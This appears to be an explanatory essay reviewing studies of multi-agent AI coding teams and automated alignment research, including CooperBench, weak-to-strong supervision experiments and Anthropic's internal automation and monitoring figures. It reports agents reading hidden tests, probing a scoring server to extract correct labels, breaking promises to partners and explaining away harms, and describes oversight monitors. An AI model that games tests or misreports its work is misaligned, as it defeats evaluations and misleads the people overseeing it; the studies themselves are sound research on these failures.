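Khatua and colleagues also tested larger teams on 46 tasks from three of the feature collections. Success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline would be expected if each additional agent brought another feature that had to work. If agents succeed independently and a pair succeeds 68.6 percent of the time, each agent succeeds 83 percent of the time, so three would all succeed 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent. The actual rates were considerably lower, which fits growing coordination trouble, though the sample is small.

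Messages didn't raise the success rate, even though agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on them. They did reduce how often both agents edited the same lines. Pairs that avoided such conflicts tended to state a plan in their first message and to mention specific files and line numbers. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still make incompatible assumptions about what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines but never discussed the values their code would use.

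The researchers read 50 failed attempts closely. The most common cause, at 42 percent of the failures, was that an agent received its partner's plan and then acted as if the partner's work would not exist. In another 32 percent, agents did not do what they had promised, and the partner could not check because it had no access to the other copy.

The models in CooperBench were about a year old by the end of 2026, but a November study with newer models found a similar gap. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) imagine two developers who each send an agent to change the same program without telling the other. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests involve the same piece of code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while the other wants an option to sort it in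 reverse. One piece of code can do both, but combining two separate solutions fails. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces have to connect, as when one agent writes a function that looks something up and the other writes code that uses the answer.

The table shows how often both requests worked in the final program when the agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
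|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that delegates each request to a helper | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |

A single handoff from one agent to the next recovered most of what the parallel agents had lost on contradictory tasks, using almost the same number of tokens. The second agent could see the first one's code and fit its own work around it. Giving each agent a second turn used more tokens without improving the results. Mediratta and colleagues found the same pattern with three open models in two different agent programs. Success on contradictory tasks averaged 60 percent for one agent, 19 percent for two agents working at once, and 60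 percent after a handoff.

The parallel agents mostly did their own halves of the work well. In 58 percent of their failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two passed the joint tests. Giving agents the tests for their own requests raised joint success only to 38 percent. A single agent given both requests and all the tests succeeded 98 percent of the time.

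Besides the effort of getting oriented, which the takeover studies measured, handoffs caused some damage. The second agent overwrote the first one's work in 15 percent of handoffs, and in 30 percent when it could see the history of earlier edits. The transcripts suggest that the second agents mistook those edits for failed attempts at their own request. The history showed what the first agent had changed but not what it had been asked to do, so a one-sentence explanation might have prevented some of the overwriting.

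In these tasks the researchers withheld each request from the other agent, which a laboratory running its own project has no reason to do. When they told both agents about both requests, success on contradictory tasks rose to 56 percent, though at 2.7 times the cost of using one agent. Working in sequence also takes longer, which the table doesn't show, because the second agent can't begin until the first has finished. The delay matters little with two agents, but with 16 it removes the speed that was the reason for having a team.

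### When shared files save communication

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, measured how much agents communicate as a team grows by recording every message and every use of a file in 1,902 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At first, the number of messages grew almost as fast as Brooks's formula predicts, though much of the growth came from a round of introductions at the start of each run. The growth leveled off in the largest teams, where agents addressed everyone at once instead of writing to each colleague.

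How much the agents messaged each other also depended on the task. In one task, each agent held part of the description of a single function, and the team had to reassemble it. Nearly every agent messaged every other agent. In another task, each agent wrote one or more steps of a calculation that passed data down a chain. With 16 agents on a longer chain, each agent messaged an average of only 0.28 others by name, out of a possible 15.

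Requiring agents to share information through files cut the number of tokens they wrote by about 42 percent in teams of eight on the first task, because one agent could write down its part of the description and the other seven could read it. On the chain task, the same rule made agents write more tokens, because they already coordinated through the files they were building. Shared notes therefore save the most tokens when many agents need the same information.

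Extra agents with nothing to contribute increased the number of messages. When eight agents worked on the description with four parts, the four without a part sent 62 percent of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

Even a few connections between tasks can cause failure. In ten runs, eight agents each programmed one step of an invoice calculation. All ten runs failed because the agents never settled whether to round the amounts after every step or only at the end, although they discussed it every time. The rounding rule affected the boundary between two agents' steps, and neither agent was responsible for it.

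Agents in the main runs could find the hidden tests, and some read them, so the success rates in those runs are unreliable. Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important comparisons with the tests inaccessible to the agents and got the same result for shared files.

### Problems that belong to nobody

The rounding failure resembles what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group is less likely to act because someone else might. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, a team had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.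 It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between catching cases and limiting cost.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the program written by a team had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the one written by a single agent. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models.

Part of the reason was that agents in teams checked less. Each had one module to write, and often nobody ran the finished program on real data to see how many patients it missed. An agent in a team that noticed the problem was less likely to fix it than one working alone, and more likely to leave it to someone else or explain it away. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether this behavior explained the gap. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled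 for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points, which could be chance.

The second programming task was to write a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. The gaps were smaller, between 3 and 17 points, and differences in checking explained them less well. In the sepsis task, a program that misses more patients also costs less to run, so that result isn't simply a loss of competence. Still, a research team can also finish all its parts without anyone having examined the whole. Thirty instances could each report a sound experiment while nobody checks whether the experiments answer the project's question.

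The most reliable way to close the gap was to have the manager write a document stating what the whole system had to achieve, and to make one programmer responsible for the finished program's safety, with permission to change any file. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed it. Destefanis and Aste found that merely naming one agent as coordinator made no reliable difference to a team's success. The safety lead may have worked better because it had a specific result to check and the authority to correct it.

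This matters for tenure because the safety lead was as new to the project as everyone else. Some of what an architect contributes comes from being responsible for the whole system, and an operator can give a fresh instance that responsibility. The instance would lack an architect's memory of earlier decisions, but a project of a few hours doesn't need it.

### Dividing the work in advance

A defender of short-lived instances can reply that Brooks's formula assumes everyone has to talk to everyone else. If a project consists of separate tasks, agents can claim them from a list, leave the results in shared files and let automated tests check the whole. This worked for most of the compiler project, and the 16 agents didn't need to talk to each other.

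Planning can extend the method to tasks that overlap slightly. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, had one agent switch a program from storing invoice amounts in dollars to storing them in whole cents, while another wrote code to add them up. Each agent's work was fine on its own and the two versions merged without conflict, but the total was wrong. This happened in all 15 trials with Claude Opus 4.8 when the agents knew nothing of each other's work, and also when the second agent received a vague warning that a teammate might be editing something. When the second agent started with a plan that specified the exact change, all 15 trials succeeded.

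The plan worked because Muku had specified beforehand which files each task would change and which parts of the program the task relied on. Somebody has to know this before the work begins. In a familiar kind of program, a capable instance can probably work it out from the code. But in research, the team may be trying to discover whether two tasks affect each other. For example, one instance testing new data and another testing a new training setting may both report an improvement, but combining the changes may still make training unstable.

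More agents may add nothing when a problem is one connected whole. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents 24 hours to build the best machine-learning system they could for each of 14 contests, a task closer to AI research than writing a compiler is. One agent working in a single long session won a medal 55.7 percent of the time. Three agents working separately on the same machine won one 52.4 percent of the time, a difference that could be chance. When the three could also message the whole group, the rate fell to 33.3 percent.

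Some of that drop came from teams submitting the wrong entry. When the researchers counted each team's best entry instead of the one it submitted, the three rates were 60.4, 60.7 and 53.0 percent. The three agents also had to share one graphics processor, so they could not run three times as many experiments. Additional instances would face the same restriction in an AI laboratory where computing power is the bottleneck, though it would be unfair for a team of programmers.

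Separate tasks also have to be different enough to be worth doing separately. Carlini's agents could choose from a long list of distinct failing tests. But researchers have to come up with their own list, and parallel agents with the same weights may all think of the same ideas.

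## Nine AI researchers sharing a forum

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine instances of Claude an open research problem, a forum for sharing findings, and five days. The instances worked in parallel and had to come up with their own research ideas. On a scale where 1 is the ideal result, they reached 0.97. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23.

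### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study this with two language models, a weak one that stands in for people and a stronger one. The weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model learns to copy the labels exactly, it will also copy the mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of finding a training method that brings out what the strong model can do despite those mistakes.

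In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares three levels of accuracy:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the teacher's accuracy, *S* is the accuracy of a student trained on the teacher's labels, and *C* is the accuracy of the same student when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80 percent of the time. A method that gets the student to 70 percent using the teacher's labels recovers half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

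Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The best of these had a PGR of 0.23.

### Nine agents for five days

Each agent was an instance of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own isolated workspace, software for training models, and the code for the methods the researchers had tuned. The agents posted findings to the forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. They did not have the correct labels, so an agent tested an idea by sending its student's answers to a server, which returned the PGR.

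The agents chose what order to work in. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to running the full training, and the agents did worse. Without a prescribed sequence, they tended to check the assumption behind an idea with a small experiment before starting a full run.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, or about 89 hours each, and the project cost roughly $18,000. Some of their successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. In one method, which scored 0.75, an agent looked at which examples the strong model already treated as similar. It then trained the student mainly on examples whose labels fitted that pattern and discarded half the data.

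### What the comparison with people tests

The two researchers knew the field well, but they spent only a week tuning methods for this task, so neither side had months of project context. The experiment shows that a team of agents can beat experts early in a project, but not how the agents would compare with someone who had worked on the problem for half a year.

The comparison also favors the agents in other ways. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could try anything and started with the researchers' code. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents may therefore have won by doing more work, without being better researchers hour for hour. A defender of short-lived instances can fairly answer that the reason to use copies is to add hours cheaply, and these hours cost only $22 each.

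The agents also had a single objective measure of success, which is why Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation." As in Engram, agents could test a doubtful claim from another agent instead of having to trust it.

Another drawback of the score was that agents could submit answers as often as they liked and so use the test data for practice. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. In a related task with math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and they could disqualify such entries only because they remembered what the score was supposed to measure.

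### When copies have the same ideas

To test whether copies settle on the same ideas, Wen and colleagues ran another team of nine agents without suggesting where to start. These agents soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly, but Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

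In the main experiment, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. One was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to weight some training examples more than others. The different suggestions kept the agents' ideas varied, and this team reached 0.97.

The researchers chose the suggestions. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas clustered around self-training again and the agents did much worse. So people supplied the variety in this experiment, though each agent needed only a vague starting point. Wen and colleagues ran one team with suggestions and one without, so chance could explain part of the difference between the two teams.

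Copies may also make the same mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors in automated research will be correlated because the agents share weights, training and data. Agreement among nine copies is weaker evidence for a result than agreement among nine people who trained in different places.

### Results that did not carry over

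To test whether the agents' ideas generalized, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 when the models judged answers to math problems and 0.47 when they judged code. The second idea scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

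The researchers also tried one idea in Anthropic's own training system, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but the method in the paper had scored only 0.78 on the chat task. The best idea may still be untested at production scale.

The method used the strong model's own preferences between two replies to correct the teacher's labels, but on the company's data those preferences were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the preferences was too simple. A researcher with months of experience on that training system might have predicted the problem, and so might an agent if somebody had written down how the model behaved on such data. The nine agents had worked only with small public models and had no way of learning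 how this one behaved.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

An experiment from August 2026 is closer to what defenders of short-lived instances propose. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behavior, five instances of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

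Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and a ranking of earlier results, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, and posted the result and code to a forum. It began each new attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file listing what it had tried and how each attempt had scored. The agents worked in parallel, and a series of sessions filled each role.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed, across three to five benchmarks. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For comparison, they paid 28 researchers to propose methods. These researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper about at least one of the behaviors. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviors.

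The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the researchers had no chance to see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

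The chance to revise may have mattered a great deal, as the two best methods for reducing deception illustrate. Both trained a model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything it read. The human author also included true statements as a safeguard, and might have improved the idea further after seeing a few results.

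As in April, the people had expertise but no long experience with the particular models and tests, so neither experiment directly tests the value of tenure.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from an expert's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. A further test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Teams received either no human idea, one to share, or five, one for each agent.

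The researchers sorted the agents' proposals into eight families and measured their variety in bits. An even spread over *k* families measures log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, so the scale runs from 0 for a single family to 3 for an even spread over all eight. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread over nearly four families, while teams with a shared idea began at 1.5. This difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, so most proposals belonged to one family. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but that could be chance.

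This seems to contradict the April result, where different starting points helped a great deal. The August agents used a newer model, had read a common survey of the literature, and received detailed proposals instead of vague hints. Any of these could explain the difference. The slight decline in variety in August also did no obvious harm, since scores kept rising. If one approach is the best, several agents can usefully work on improving it.

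The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. In April, the researchers had carried an idea from small models to a large one, but here the agent could test its ideas directly on the large model. The tests covered only the ten behaviors the agent was trying to improve, so they don't show that the two versions were equally safe overall.

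### Working without the forum

Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing findings but report no run with sharing switched off, so the comparison does not show how much the agents gained from reading one another's findings. In their development trials, agents did best when the system copied every finding into their own workspaces. Agents that had to search a remote collection mostly used keywords, while those with local copies came across findings they would not have known to look for. Giving agents local copies may partly remedy the trouble that successors have with large archives.

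Chen and colleagues switched off the forum in a set of runs on sycophancy. They also tried removing internet access and the literature survey.

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, internet and survey | 23.3% |
| Internet and survey, no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and survey, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

The agents scored about six percentage points lower without the forum, and nearly nine points lower without the survey when they also had no internet. But each figure comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated a run with nothing changed, the results differed by more than these gaps. The agents also appeared to do better without the internet, which is another sign that the figures are noisy. So neither experiment gives reliable evidence that shared findings, rather than many hours of work and a clear score, made the agents successful.

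### Judging what is worth doing

In both experiments, people chose an important problem and built a test to distinguish good answers from bad ones. This work might still require a researcher who has spent months on a project, because she knows which questions are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas might make up for a lack of research "taste". Wen and colleagues go further and ask whether taste is needed at all if the agents' ideas are varied enough. Their argument is strong when testing an idea takes little computing time. Training a model took less than two hours in the April experiment and about half an hour in August, so it mattered little if most of the agents' ideas failed. A laboratory can't test 150 ideas if each needs a long run on thousands of processors, so it has to choose among them. The argument also depends on somebody being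 able to score the results.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make such choices when there is no score. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to say which proposal experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77 percent.

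Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. Four people rated each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. Baig and colleagues report that the experts at first agreed only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments that a researcher still felt strongly about after the discussion. The benchmark includes only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. The 77 percent therefore describes clear cases, and expert taste may be much less dependable on ordinary ones than people assume.

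The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain, because each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Part of the gap arises because models gave proposals too much credit for closely answering the question in front of them, a quality the researchers were told to disregard. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 percent of the time.

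Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, a test of judgment, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

TASTE measures general judgment in a field, not what someone learns from months on one project. The researchers were reading about projects they had not worked on, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. The study is still relevant to notes because Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments, much like the record of decisions a departing researcher might leave. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. Models often used them to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning to judge proposals better. A list of past choices was not enough to pass on the judgment behind them, though a fuller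 explanation of each decision might work better.

### Who led the work at Anthropic

Experiments with a ready-made score show what agents can do under good conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate of how much they do in the company's ordinary work, as part of an effort to show outsiders how fast AI is taking over its own development. It estimated that Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

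The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's internal records, including chat messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One instance of Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance rated how automated it was.

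The ratings use a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "Leading", one level below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude did not work with full autonomy on any of the tasks that Anthropic measured, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work.

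Claude was judging its own contribution, and a model that cannot reliably tell a good research proposal from a bad one may also misjudge which part of a task was difficult. The estimate also doesn't show who wrote the high-level instructions. If researchers who have been on a project for months write them, they supply much of the project context in a few sentences. An AI system could then lead a large share of the tasks while still depending on long-tenured staff.

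Anthropic uses automatic monitors in addition to the people supervising individual tasks. One monitor checks actions before an agent carries them out. In August, it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion actions. Another reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those transcripts go to a person.

Even people who read the agents' work may struggle to follow it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which each run of automated research produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of proposed changes. Researchers who looked through them often came away with mistaken impressions. Someone who knows the project well might notice more, but would still need time to read it all.

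Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. They could check whether Claude's performance on the tasks it leads depends on how long the supervisor has worked on the project. If Claude does as well under newcomers as under veterans, that would be better evidence than the 26 percent figure that it could replace long-tenured researchers.
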